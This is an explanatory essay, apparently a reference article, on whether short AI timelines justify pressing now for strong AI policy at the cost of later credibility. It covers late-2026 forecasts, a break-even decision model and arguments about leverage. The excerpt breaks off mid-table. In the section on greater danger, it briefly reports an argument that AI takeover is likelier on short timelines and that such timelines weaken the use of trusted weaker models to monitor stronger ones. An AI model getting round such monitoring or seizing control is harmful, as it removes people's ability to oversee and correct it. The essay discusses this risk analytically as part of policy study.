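# Whether short AI timelines justify immediate political action at the cost of long-term credibility

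## What is being decided, and by whom

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), a timeline is a forecast of when AI will change society as deeply as the industrial revolution did. Some researchers, campaigners and officials now expect that change within a few years. They have some influence over policy but disagree about how to use it. One camp wants to press at once for strong measures, such as a halt to training the most capable systems, while the other would ask for less now to preserve its credibility for later.

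At the end of 2026, an adviser to a legislative committee might read a forecast that AI companies will be able to hand their research over to machines during 2027. She could ask the committee for something on the scale of the forecast. One such plan, which AI Futures Project director Daniel Kokotajlo described to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), would replace the race between developers with roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development. Or she could ask for disclosure rules and whistleblower protections, which is about what California and New York have already enacted. If she asks for the slow decade and the forecast is wrong, the committee will remember, and it may not read her memo in 2036. If she asks only for disclosure rules and the forecast is right, she will have kept the committee's trust but not used it to seek stronger measures while she still could.

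### The terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, traces the idea to a 2016 definition by Holden Karnofsky and gives two common measures: a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, or the automation of a substantial share of cognitive work. A system that wrote most of the world's software but left growth at 2% a year would not meet the growth measure.

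Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a different threshold. Sarma and colleagues use the term for systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Such a system could exist inside one company for months with little effect outside it, so they distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed, and when it affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who sees no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

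A person's AI timeline is a probability distribution over the dates when AI might reach a given capability. The timeline is short if a large share of the probability falls within about five years. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. An adviser who passes this on as "by 2028" leaves out the other 50% chance, that it would come later or never.

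Credibility is how ready an audience is to act on what a person or group says, so it varies by audience. On 5 November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, published the results of an 11-week investigation inside the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence. Within days, several prominent forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier, but a sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) said the report "is missing too much".

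Political capital is the goodwill, access and support that an actor can use to get a policy adopted. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gave an example of how to budget it. She had a long list of facts that she thought AI companies should publish about their internal use of AI. Asked which fights to pick, she said that winning the whole list was not a top priority, and that she would fight for the few items that would best reveal a runaway acceleration. An actor can have political capital without credibility. For example, a company lobbyist may be able to get a meeting with any senator but still fail to persuade them about risk.

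### Two uses of "crunch time"

Crunch time is the period just before and during the arrival of transformative AI, when decisions matter most and little time is left to prepare. People have used the phrase for both the present and a future period, and advice that suits one may be bad for the other.

*Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI (Part 2)* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), an interview with the researcher Carl Shulman, uses "crunch time" for a period still to come. The host, Rob Wiblin, says that Shulman opposes voluntary pauses by companies but sees a stronger case for binding international controls "once we're closer to 'crunch time'". Shulman himself told 80,000 Hours that this stage is marked by AI that can automate the further improvement of AI. Cotra gave a more exact definition when Wiblin interviewed her on 20 October 2025. She meant the window in which AI rapidly speeds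 up AI research, which on the default path might last perhaps twelve months before systems grow too powerful to control. At the time, she expected AI that beats the best human experts at all remote work to arrive in the early 2030s. Half a year later, a second podcast, Cognitive Revolution, released the same conversation under the present-tense title *It's Crunch Time*.

In *The Game Board has been Flipped*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 28 January 2025, Alex Lintz wrote that "there's a good chance we're entering crunch time." His reasons were a general move towards short timelines, the new Trump administration, a new way of improving models by letting them compute for longer before they answer, cheap and capable Chinese models, and a wave of spending on data centres. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently said that they expected AGI within three years.

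Because he expected AI to arrive soon, he advised people to heavily discount any plan that needs several years, and to be able to say how their present work would matter within a few. He favoured communication aimed at the general public and at right-leaning elites, demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, jobs inside the leading companies, and policy proposals designed to suit the Trump administration. He gave lower priority to work with the EU and the UK, and to federal versions of California's failed safety bill SB 1047. He also warned against alienating the left, since Democrats would matter if AI took longer, and suggested that some people could work towards long-term goals while others pursued near-term change. He reported that nearly everyone he knew of who had expected AI to take longer had moved to timelines of less than five years. That period runs to early 2030, so it is too early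 to judge their forecasts.

The two senses rest on different tests. Shulman's test is a capability, and someone who accepts all of his reasoning could still support strong controls in late 2026 by arguing that the stage has begun. Cotra, who has since joined METR, seems close to that view. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her as saying, based on the November report, that Anthropic appears to have already crossed the threshold of "dramatic acceleration". The answer also depends on the kind of work. If timelines are short, the crunch has already passed for work with a long lead time, such as recruiting undergraduates who will advise governments in ten years.

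### Whose choice it is

Sarma and colleagues point out that two people who accept the same forecast may still act differently because they have different objectives, constraints and tolerance for risk. The committee adviser is only one of the people who might face this decision.

Campaign groups such as PauseAI, which organises street protests, try to influence the public and the press. They have few private relationships with officials to damage, but their own supporters would lose patience if a predicted date for advanced AI proved wrong.

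Think tanks depend on being consulted again, and they have taken opposite approaches to forecasts. RAND endorses none, while the AI Futures Project put a year in the title of its best-known work, the scenario *AI 2027*. METR is in a more awkward position than either because, although it takes no money from the AI companies, they decide how much access it gets. Mother Jones cites critics who doubt that it can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

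Policy staff at the companies have evidence that outsiders want. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report by saying that the material was proprietary and could help competitors. A year earlier, Cotra had said that companies invite imitation if they reveal very fast research progress and discourage their investors if they reveal slow progress. A company with these incentives may be sincere when it tells an official that AGI is near, but the official has reason to discount the statement.

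Funders lose less by waiting than anyone else on the list, because they can spend their money later. Cotra and Wiblin discussed a plan in which Open Philanthropy would hold billions of dollars until crunch time, then spend it very quickly on computing power so that AI systems could work on safety problems. If crunch time came late, Open Philanthropy would still have the money.

Officials make the decision and take the blame for it. In Shulman's example of early Covid-19 vaccine purchases, an official who pays for a vaccine that fails is embarrassed, but one who buys too slowly is not clearly blamed for the resulting deaths, so a cautious official waits. Officials also react strongly to how an adviser frames the matter. Sarma and colleagues cite exercises from 2024 in which participants' recommendations varied widely with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had.

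In practice the roles overlap. Cotra went from a funder to an evaluator. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI, said in a personal capacity in November 2026 that there was "a reasonable chance" of disaster within six months. Because so few people hold these positions, outsiders may well blame the whole group for one person's failed forecast.

### The forecasts at the end of 2026

Much of the variation among current forecasts arises because they predict different events. The AI Futures Project publishes its own forecasts. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports forecasts from an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) reports forecasts from AI Impacts, which surveys researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. The website Metaculus pools its users' predictions.

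| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast | Condition or caveat | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI | Likely during 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | None stated separately | Lifland and colleagues |
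| Forecasting Research Institute panel, April–May 2026 | AGI: outdoes a top-tenth professional in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | Median 2050 | A demanding definition, with a ceiling on cost | Lee |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI by the site's own criteria | About 2033 | A lower bar than many definitions | Sarma and colleagues |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 | 2098 when the question is about automating every occupation | Portfolio |

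The AI Futures Project's forecast is new. As late as 16 August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly moved. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer from this a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Kokotajlo's August model had assigned a probability of less than 4% to an effect that large by November.

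The group then used several methods to forecast when the superhuman researcher would arrive. Extending the recent rate in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their own work gives mid-2028. In the runs of the group's full model that match METR's estimate, the median is February 2027. The group names METR's report as its biggest single source and warns that it published in a hurry. It has also revised its forecasts in both directions before. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the full automation of coding three to five years later, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved the forecast earlier again.

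The 2027 date relies heavily on one company's data, most of which outsiders cannot check. Later in November, OpenAI published fuller data on its own research and found only a small increase in the pace, on a measure similar to METR's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal figures that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks, and that the gap is growing. Even thezvi, who shares the alarm, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

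The other three forecasts in the table predate METR's report, so they do not reflect those forecasters' views of it. The panel's 2050 date is also for a demanding milestone, so the gap between it and 2027 does not amount to a 23-year disagreement.

The companies speak more loosely. Sarma and colleagues report that in early 2026 some leaders of frontier laboratories placed AGI one to four years away. Anthropic has named early 2027 for "powerful AI", a term its chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses to mean roughly a system more intelligent than a Nobel laureate in most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction at all, but says the prediction could have been more precise and is unlikely to come true. Google's leaders have described a process without saying when it will end. According to *2027*, a post on the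 personal blog therandomarchivist, co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI). Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, while nearly everyone else had expected slower progress than occurred, which gives officials some reason not to dismiss the companies' claims as salesmanship.

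The worst kind of forecast for the adviser to repeat is one without a definition. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" but does not define the term, and Lee objects that it is unclear how anyone will score the prediction in a year. A forecast's conditions can also get lost when it is repeated. The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes that nobody slows development. If the adviser cites it, wins a slowdown, and 2027 then passes without the predicted events, her critics can say that the forecast failed.

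### The two positions

Supporters of immediate action argue that if the decisive year may be 2027, credibility saved for the 2030s could be useless by then. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think the companies are not on track to build a superhuman AI researcher that does what they intend. This view does not require short timelines to be very likely. Lintz thought that even a 30% chance of timelines shorter than four years could be enough to make the short scenario a top priority.

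The case for waiting is that a strong measure does the most good, and gets the most support, once dangerous capabilities are obvious, and that people who have used up their credibility on an early demand will have too little left by then. Those who wait can still support smaller measures in the meantime. Shulman welcomed rules that made companies report the training of powerful new models to the government, because the rules imposed little burden and kept a later pause possible.

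Either side could be wrong about the date, so thezvi concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback in case 2027 passes and nothing happens.

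## How a timeline forecast enters the decision

Suppose the committee adviser thinks there is a 40% chance that transformative AI will arrive before 2029. To decide whether to ask for the slow decade, she also has to judge how much the request would achieve if AI does arrive by then, and how much credibility she would lose if it does not. A small model shows how these judgements combine. It is an original illustration, with numbers invented only to make the arithmetic easy.

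### A two-period model

The adviser can act loudly by asking for the strong measure now and giving the short timeline as her reason. Or she can be patient by asking only for disclosure rules and saving her credibility for a later request. AI then arrives early, with probability p, or late, with probability 1 − p. The model scores loud action by how much better or worse it turns out than patience, in arbitrary units.

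G is the expected gain from loud action if AI arrives early, allowing for the chance that the committee refuses her request. For example, if the strong measure would be worth 40 units and her request raises its chance of passing by ten percentage points, G is 4.

If AI arrives late, the committee remembers that her forecast was wrong, and she loses a share, c, of the influence she would otherwise have had in later years. If that influence is worth V, she loses cV. But raising the issue early also has a benefit, b. For example, a committee that rejects the slow decade in 2026 may still hire someone who understands AI. Her net loss is therefore cV − b.

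Loud action is the better choice when its expected gain exceeds its expected loss:

pG > (1 − p)(cV − b)

Collecting the terms that contain p on the left gives p(G + cV − b) > cV − b. When cV exceeds b, dividing both sides by the bracket gives the rule:

**act now if p > (cV − b) / (G + cV − b)**

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. When cV is no larger than b, loud action does no net harm even if AI comes late, so she should act no matter how unlikely early arrival is.

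Suppose V is 10, c is 0.3, b is 1 and G is 4. If AI arrives late, she loses 3 units of influence and gains 1 unit of benefit, a net loss of 2. The break-even probability is 2 / (4 + 2), or 33%, so with a forecast of 40% she should ask for the slow decade. Suppose instead that the law she wants would take effect too late to matter if AI arrives before 2029. G falls to 1, the break-even probability rises to 2 / (1 + 2), or 67%, and she should wait. If G is 4 again but the committee easily forgives failed forecasts, so that c is only 0.1, the loss of 1 cancels the benefit of 1 and the break-even probability is zero.

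The table starts from the first set of numbers and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Starting value | Break-even if the input halves | Break-even if the input doubles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| c, share of later influence lost | 0.3 | 11% | 56% |
| V, value of later influence | 10 | 11% | 56% |
| G, gain if AI arrives early | 4 | 50% | 20% |
| b, benefit of raising the issue early | 1 | 38% | 20% |

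The share c and the value V have the same effect because only their product matters, and that effect is the largest in the table. It is so large because b offsets part of the loss, so doubling c doubles the gross loss from 3 to 6 but more than doubles the net loss, from 2 to 5. In practice G may matter just as much, because it can vary far more than twofold. A law that arrives too late may achieve almost nothing, and as G approaches zero the break-even probability approaches 100%.

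### Why the same forecast can support both sides

The adviser's colleague might also put the chance of arrival before 2029 at 40% but want to wait, because he thinks no bill could take effect in time, which makes his G 1. The adviser wants to act because she thinks regulators could use powers they already have, which makes her G 4. Discussing AI progress would not resolve their disagreement, which is about administrative law. A street campaigner with a c of 0.1 would also want to act. If all three cut their forecast to 5%, the adviser would switch to waiting, but the campaigner would still act.

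Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that forecasters give an official little help by telling her that an event has a 20% chance if she does not know whether she can change the outcome. They recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate what would happen under different policies. These would help the adviser estimate G as well as p.

The model also helps an adviser judge when a better forecast is worth the effort. At a 40% probability, loud action is better than patience by only 0.4 units (1.6 in expected gain, less 1.2 in expected loss). At 30%, it is worse by 0.2. An adviser this close to her break-even probability loses little by choosing wrongly. At 70%, loud action is better by 2.2 units, so she would lose much more by choosing wrongly.

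The risk of human extinction is a reason to raise V as well as G, because AI that arrives in 2040 could be just as dangerous as AI that arrives early, and the adviser's influence could help prevent that disaster too. Some readers will want to raise only G, from 4 to 100 for example. The break-even probability would then fall to about 2%, and almost anyone should act. Sarma and colleagues warn that this style of argument, taken to extremes, can justify nearly any level of precautionary spending. If G, V and b all grow by the same factor, the break-even probability doesn't change, so the size of the disaster is not enough to decide whether to act. The adviser also needs to know whether her effort does more good in the early case than in the late one. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) treats that comparison as separate from the probability of each case.

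### Why the median date is the wrong input

The rule uses the probability that AI arrives before the adviser could use her saved credibility. People usually quote the median of a timeline instead, which is the date by which a forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. Two forecasters may share a median of 2033 while one gives 10% to arrival before 2029 and the other gives 35%. If the adviser could use her saved credibility from 2029 and the break-even probability is 33%, she should wait under the first forecast and act now under the second.

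The probability of short timelines depends heavily on where the cut-off is set. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord takes a forecast Daniel Kokotajlo had published for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and divides it by US presidential term. The forecast has a median of 2030, with 28% of the probability in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% in all later terms.

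If the adviser expects a more receptive administration in January 2029, she can use her saved credibility then, so p is 28% and she should wait. If she doesn't expect one until 2033, p is 63% and she should act. The two cases use the same timeline forecast and differ only in what she expects from American politics.

Planning on the median means rounding p to zero or one. An adviser whose median is 2030 and whose cut-off is January 2029 will assume early arrival won't happen, and so ignore a 28% chance of it. If she moves the cut-off to 2033, she will treat early arrival as certain and ignore the credibility she would lose in a false alarm.

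Forecasts also change quickly. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that his median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first quarter of 2026. An automated coder is AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than give it up. By November, the AI Futures Project put the probability of top-expert AI before 2028 at 35–65%. An adviser who relied on that group and had a break-even probability of 33% would have had reason to switch from patience to loud action during the year. With a break-even probability of 10%, she would have acted all along, and with one of 80%, she would still be waiting.

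She must also use a probability for the right event. In the August update by Lifland and colleagues, Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. He had lowered these from his model's 70% and nearly 90%, which he thought too confident. An automated coder is a lower threshold than transformative AI, so using his 60% in the rule would overstate the case for acting.

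### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord thinks the usual argument between short and long timelines is a mistake for most people. He thinks anyone who takes the experts' disagreement seriously should spread their probability over a wide range of dates. Dario Amodei said in early 2025 that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses" was possible by 2026 or 2027 and almost certain by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Both are well informed, so an outsider who holds a narrow forecast near either date has to be nearly sure that the people on the other side are wrong.

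Ord adds that the experts' distributions are wide. Kokotajlo is one of the best-known advocates of short timelines, yet the 80% interval in the forecast above ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. In 2023 he, Ajeya Cotra and Erdil each estimated when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a good deal. Kokotajlo has since moved his estimate later, and Erdil has moved his earlier.

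Ord forecasts when we will have AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He gives such AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years.

The argument from disagreement has limits because, as with the forecasts at the end of 2026, some of the spread arises because experts are predicting different events or have seen different evidence. But neither explains the width of Kokotajlo's own interval.

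Broad timelines can still justify acting now. Ord's 20% probability is below the 33% break-even probability in the first example, so someone who shared his forecast and those numbers would wait. If c were 0.1, the same person would act, and if G were 8, the break-even probability would be exactly 20%. Ord says that governments, academics and civil society should do more to prepare for early arrival. He worries that people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging against early arrival and started betting on it.

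Ord expects two mistakes from officials who hear about the uncertainty over when transformative AI will arrive. A minister may pick whichever date suits him, since the experts cannot rule it out. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not. Or the minister may wait for the experts to agree. Ord thinks they probably will not agree until transformative AI is upon them, when only crude responses will still be possible.

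#### Plans that depend on one date

Naming a year also does harm in public. Forecasters may mean it as a median, but Ord thinks most listeners hear a deadline and may start to complain once it passes. He expects some of this in 2027 because of the scenario *AI 2027*. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland said the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By the time they published it, according to Ord, 2027 had become an illustration of how early things might happen. Few readers noticed the change, and a year later Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) still called 2027 "that prophesied AGI moment", while also reporting that the group had moved its forecast to between 2029 and 2032. In the model's terms, naming a year raises c because it gives the audience a date after which it can declare the forecast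 wrong.

Policies can also depend on one date. Ord gives the example of American controls on exporting advanced chips to China. If transformative AI arrives soon, the controls may keep China behind. If it arrives in 2035, China will have had 13 years of strong incentives to build its own chip industry, and the controls may have helped it get ahead. Ord says the White House considered this danger when it drafted the rules but focused on shorter timelines.

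For long projects, Ord discounts a project's value by the chance that transformative AI arrives before it pays off, rather than relying on a single date. A book takes about five years from first plan to real influence. If there is a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives before then, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. Many people would abandon the book because "AGI is five years away", and Ord admits that he once reasoned similarly. He now guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

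The calculation assumes that work is equally valuable whenever it produces results. *Timelines to what?*, a post on the funder Coefficient Giving's newsletter, shows what can happen without that assumption. It considers a two-year master's degree in public policy, starting in January 2027, that would make the student 40% more effective in each later year. With a single arrival date at the end of 2033, the two options tie, because seven years at ordinary effectiveness equal five years at 1.4 times that. With a full distribution of arrival dates, the degree comes out slightly ahead.

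The author then asks when the decisions that matter most for AI will be made, using rough estimates from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He puts 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. On those figures, the degree is clearly the better choice. Finally, the author multiplies each period's share by a guess at how much one person's work counts in it, with three times the weight before 2029 and a third of the weight after 2036. This raises the share before 2029 to 44% and makes the degree the worse choice. The author says the multipliers may be "totally wrong". Even so, the answer changed twice while the forecast of AI progress stayed the same, which is a good reason to distrust any plan justified only by a median forecast.

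### How well the assumptions hold

Dividing the future into two periods leaves out the possibility that the adviser's credibility will recover after a failed forecast. With Kokotajlo's four presidential terms and the first set of numbers, loud action has an expected value of −0.32 if she can use her saved credibility from January 2029, so she should wait. Now suppose that the committee would forget a failed forecast by 2033, and that her influence matters only around the time AI arrives. The failure then hurts her only if AI arrives in the next presidential term, which has a 35% chance. Her expected loss of influence falls from 2.16 units to 1.05, the expected value of loud action rises to 0.79, and she should act. The sooner she expects the committee to forget a failed forecast, the easier loud action is to justify.

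Real choices also come in degrees. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* presents a model for funders that spreads spending over many years and uses a mixture of timeline forecasts rather than a single one. A funder can spend a little more this year and a little less next year. The adviser has some of the same freedom, since she can request something between disclosure rules and a decade-long slowdown, but she must either predict that the world will change by 2029 or not.

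The model probably goes too far in treating saved credibility as worthless once AI has arrived early. *Timelines to what?* reports that Greenblatt gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated by March 2031, yet places 40% of decision importance after 2036. People would still have to decide how to use the technology and who controls it, and an adviser whose warning had come true might have more influence over those decisions. If that were worth 2 units, it would raise G from 4 to 6 and lower the break-even probability to 25%. But she might also have pressed so hard in 2026 that nobody invited her back before the crisis came. If that instead lowered G from 4 to 2, the break-even probability would be 50%.

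Her audiences react differently. Suppose half of V is influence with the committee, where c is 0.5, and half is influence with the public, where c is 0.1. Her total loss is 2.5 + 0.5 = 3 units, the same as before. If she could warn only the public, she would lose 0.5, which is less than the benefit b, and speaking would make sense at almost any probability, provided that public pressure still achieved something. But committee members read newspapers, so a public warning would reach them too.

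Other people bear part of the cost as well, because, as Ord also warns, one failed forecast can discredit a whole community. If the adviser's failed forecast also cost her allies 2 units of influence, the net loss would be 4 and the break-even probability for the group would be 50%. With her forecast of 40%, she would be right to speak if only her own losses counted and wrong if everyone's did. A group of people who each consider only their own reputation will therefore raise too many alarms. (The same reasoning applies to b, which others may enjoy without having taken any risk, so the error can run the other way.)

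In the model, a warning is either right or wrong, but most forecasts of AI progress have ended up somewhere in between. Lifland and colleagues estimated in August that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the speed forecast in *AI 2027*. Todd found that when AI company leaders said something would happen in six months, six to eighteen months would have been a good estimate. If a committee sees AI transform programming in 2028 while the rest of the economy has changed little, it may decide the adviser was early and give her some credit. If half of the late cases looked like that, and c in those cases were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the average c would be 0.2 and the break-even probability would drop from 33% to 20%. She can improve her chances of partial credit by stating in advance what she expects to see along the way. Redwood Research wished Anthropic had done this when predicting powerful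 AI by early 2027.

The hardest assumption to check is that the forecaster's interests have not influenced p. A campaigner whose donors expect AI soon has a reason to find short timelines convincing, and a think tank that depends on good relations with officials has a reason to doubt them. Agreement between forecasters is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Sarma and colleagues note, forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives and can make the same errors. In the August update, Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because three methods of predicting the automated coder had given him nearly the same date, but he had chosen the inputs to all three. The update acknowledges that the choice of inputs may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming existing views, despite an effort not to look at the results first.

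The probability also depends on what other people do. If the adviser takes her 40% from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, she has to allow for the chance that governments or companies slow AI development without her. Suppose she puts that chance at one in four and thinks a slowdown would delay arrival past 2029. Her p is then three-quarters of 40%, or 30%, and on the first set of numbers she should wait.

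## Whether action counts for more if AI arrives soon

An adviser who gives early arrival a 30% chance could reasonably spend most of her time preparing for it if an hour of her work did much more good in the early case than in the late one. Leverage is how much a given effort improves the outcome if AI arrives at a given date. It affects the break-even probability through G and V. Many people who work on AI risk assume that leverage is highest if AI arrives soon.

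In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney lists four reasons to think action counts for more if AI arrives soon. Few people will have worked on the problem by then, and it is easier to predict who will build the AI and how. Much of the danger may lie in scenarios where AI arrives early. People who prepare for early AI can also turn to long-term work if it doesn't arrive, but those who start with long-term work may not have time to switch. Delaney also lists five reasons to favour later dates, and finds it hard to say how the nine balance.

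### Few people at work

If AI arrives in 2028, most of the people who will have prepared for it are already at work. If it arrives in 2040, governments and a new generation of researchers will have had time to join them. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, put this argument into a formula:

value of work on early AI ÷ value of work on late AI = P × N × R

P is how many times as likely early AI is as late AI. N is how many times as relevant today's work would be to early AI as to late AI. R is how many times as much total work will have been done before late AI arrives as before early AI arrives. A large R favours working on early AI because work has diminishing returns. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, Cotton-Barratt expects the chance of solving it to rise roughly with the logarithm of the work done. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps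 as much as going from 100 to 200, so one extra person adds ten times as much to the smaller group.

He asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. The medians were 0.22 for P, 1.5 for N and 10 for R. Their product is 3.3, so work on early AI was about three times as valuable as work on late AI, even though early AI seemed much less likely. But the estimates of R ran from 1.4 to 30, and at 1.4, with the other medians unchanged, work on late AI is more valuable. By "early" he meant within 20 years, so his P is out of date, but the formula still works with other numbers. If the adviser gives early arrival a 40% chance and late arrival 60%, P is 0.67, and with an N of 1 she should favour work on early AI if R is above 1.5.

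The formula assumes that work done now has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes instead that effort grows exponentially and that a 1% boost today is still a 1% boost decades later. In that model, work on late AI is about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AI. He built the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. Delaney adds that many people in the field are young, and will be more senior and influential if AI takes longer.

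The assumption of diminishing returns also fits research better than politics. If a bill needs 51 votes and has 30, a 31st achieves nothing unless 20 more follow. An adviser who asks alone for a decade of slower AI development may have less influence than each of fifty advisers who ask for it together.

### Familiar companies and politicians

In its post about the master's degree, Coefficient Giving's newsletter, Multiplier, draws on Ryan Greenblatt to argue that if AI arrives soon, people can already name the companies and countries likely to build it, the techniques they will use and the politicians who will be in office. In a 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord used the difficulty of predicting distant threats as a reason to put off specific research. Someone who spends a decade on a distant threat may pick the wrong one, or do what others would have done anyway, and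 Ord thought such research could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. That reason for waiting no longer applies to AI that might arrive in 2028.

Advocates may know who will make the decisions and still be unable to persuade them. Delaney notes that if the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to accept AI safety regulation, political work may be more promising on longer timelines. By contrast, Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor point out in Forethought's research note of January 2026 that many people in AI safety now work at the leading developers or collaborate with them. MacAskill and Taylor expect that access to shrink if a government takes over AI development, and to shrink further if the lead passes to China. So if AI arrives soon, a proposal that a company could adopt by itself may be more valuable, while one that needs the president's signature may gain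 little.

### Greater danger

MacAskill and Taylor think an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity, is more likely on short timelines. AI that arrives soon will probably improve faster once it can do its own research, leaving people less time to react. It also weakens a leading safety strategy of having weaker, trusted models monitor and constrain stronger ones. On the other hand, today's systems gain a good understanding of human values by learning from human writing, whereas a later kind of AI might not.

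If most of the danger lies in scenarios where AI arrives soon, that seems a good reason to work on those scenarios. Delaney calls this firefighting. Someone who thinks disaster is fairly unlikely overall may still believe that most of the risk comes from AI arriving unusually fast, before anyone is ready.

But extra danger raises leverage only up to a point. Suppose a given effort doubles the odds of survival. It would raise a 95% chance of survival to about 97%, a 50% chance to 67%, and a 1% chance to only 2%. People who debate AI risk call this pattern the logistic success curve. Effort has little effect near either end of the curve and a large effect in the middle. Someone who expects a 50% chance of survival with early AI and 95% with late AI should therefore favour the early case, where the same effort adds seven times as much to the chance of survival. Someone who expects 1% with early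 AI and 50% with late AI should favour the late case, where it adds 17 times as much.

Delaney calls that second strategy "playing to your outs". The phrase comes from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, through a 2022 post titled *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. A player who is far behind stops trying to limit the damage, works out which cards could still win the game, and plays as if one of them will come. Similarly, if there is almost no hope should AI arrive early, the strategy is to act as if it will arrive slowly.

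Commenters on the post objected that a *Magic* player can list the winning cards, but nobody can list all the ways humanity might survive. One added that the next few turns may be less devastating than the player fears. The objection is especially strong for timelines. Someone who disregards the possibility that AI arrives in 2027 has to be confident that the chance of survival in that case is close to 1% rather than, say, 20%, and few people have good evidence for either figure. Disregarding it also lets her stop thinking about the most frightening case, so she has reason to check her argument twice.

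### What the future is worth in each case

Delaney's last reason for favouring later dates is that more time to prepare may make the best futures easier to reach. To estimate how much difference this makes, MacAskill and Taylor compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development.

If that happens by the end of 2027, they expect one of today's leading American companies to get there first, in a world much like the present one, with no binding international agreements on transformative AI. People working on safety would be fairly rich from investments in AI companies but unable to spend most of the money in time. If it happened in 2035, the leader would probably still be American, though China would have a substantial chance, and governments would have had a decade of experience with AI at today's level or above. If it happened in 2045, China and the United States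 would be about equally likely to lead, and progress after automation would probably be slower.

In this framework, a person can improve the long-term future in two ways. She can reduce the chance of an AI takeover. Her impact is then the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Or she can make a future without a takeover better, for example by preventing a coup. Her impact is then the improvement multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens.

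Each author estimated how good the future would be without a takeover by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability assumes that the outcomes in the rows above it went well.

| Probability of | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoiding rule by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
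| People with good enough values having power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
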